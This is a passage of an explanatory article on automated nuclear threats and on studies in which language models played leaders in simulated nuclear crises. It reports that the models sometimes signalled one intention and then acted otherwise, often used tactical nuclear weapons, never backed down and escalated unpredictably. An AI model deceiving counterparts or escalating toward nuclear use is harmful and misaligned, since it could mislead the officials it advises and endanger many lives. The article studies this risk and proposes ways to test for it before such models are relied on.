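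A state might want others to think it had automated its weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed more than 100 British members of Parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Everyone read that Russia threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened, but some were told that a computer would launch it automatically and others that Russian leaders would control it. Members of the public were 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat when it was automated. MPs did not find the automated threat more believable on average, but they were nine points more likely to support backing down in response to it.

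The result for MPs is weak evidence. If about 50 MPs read each version and their opinions were evenly divided, chance alone would often produce a difference of nine or ten points. Respondents were also told that the automated system existed, whereas a real government would have to judge whether Russia was bluffing.

Horowitz suggests that rivals could start with measures that reveal less. They could notify each other about accidents involving autonomous systems, much as the American and Soviet navies agreed to rules for avoiding incidents at sea. They might also share ways to make nuclear systems safer without making them more capable. Neither measure would reveal a hidden system, but a working communication channel would let a government ask about a strange reading before acting on it.

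### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can't observe a language model advising a president in a real nuclear crisis, so they test models in simulated ones. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear states. Each leader could signal one intention and then do something else. In about 95% of the 21 games, at least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave in or withdrew, although some reduced the violence.

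In an earlier study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had copies of the same model run eight imaginary countries. All five models they tested tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, but they seldom used nuclear weapons. Payne's result may differ because the models were newer or because the players began in a nuclear confrontation.

Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Their choices were often similar overall but differed on particular actions. Telling a model that its imaginary team members were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change its choices. A model may therefore be a poor guide to how a particular foreign leader would behave.

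These studies do not predict that a model would start a nuclear war. War games have no real consequences for the players, and a model may respond as if it were continuing a story in which escalation is expected. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, and armed forces may adapt their own models in secret. No government is known to let a language model decide on a nuclear launch. The more realistic worry is that officials will get advice from a model when they are tired, frightened and short of time.

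A military could test this before relying on such a model by running the same crisis hundreds of times on a classified network, changing only the deadline or the evidence that the enemy has a hidden weapon. If the model recommended attacking much more often when that evidence was weak but alarming, officials would know not to trust its advice on whether to attack. They could then share the test with a rival, which could run it on its own secret model without revealing the model or the results.
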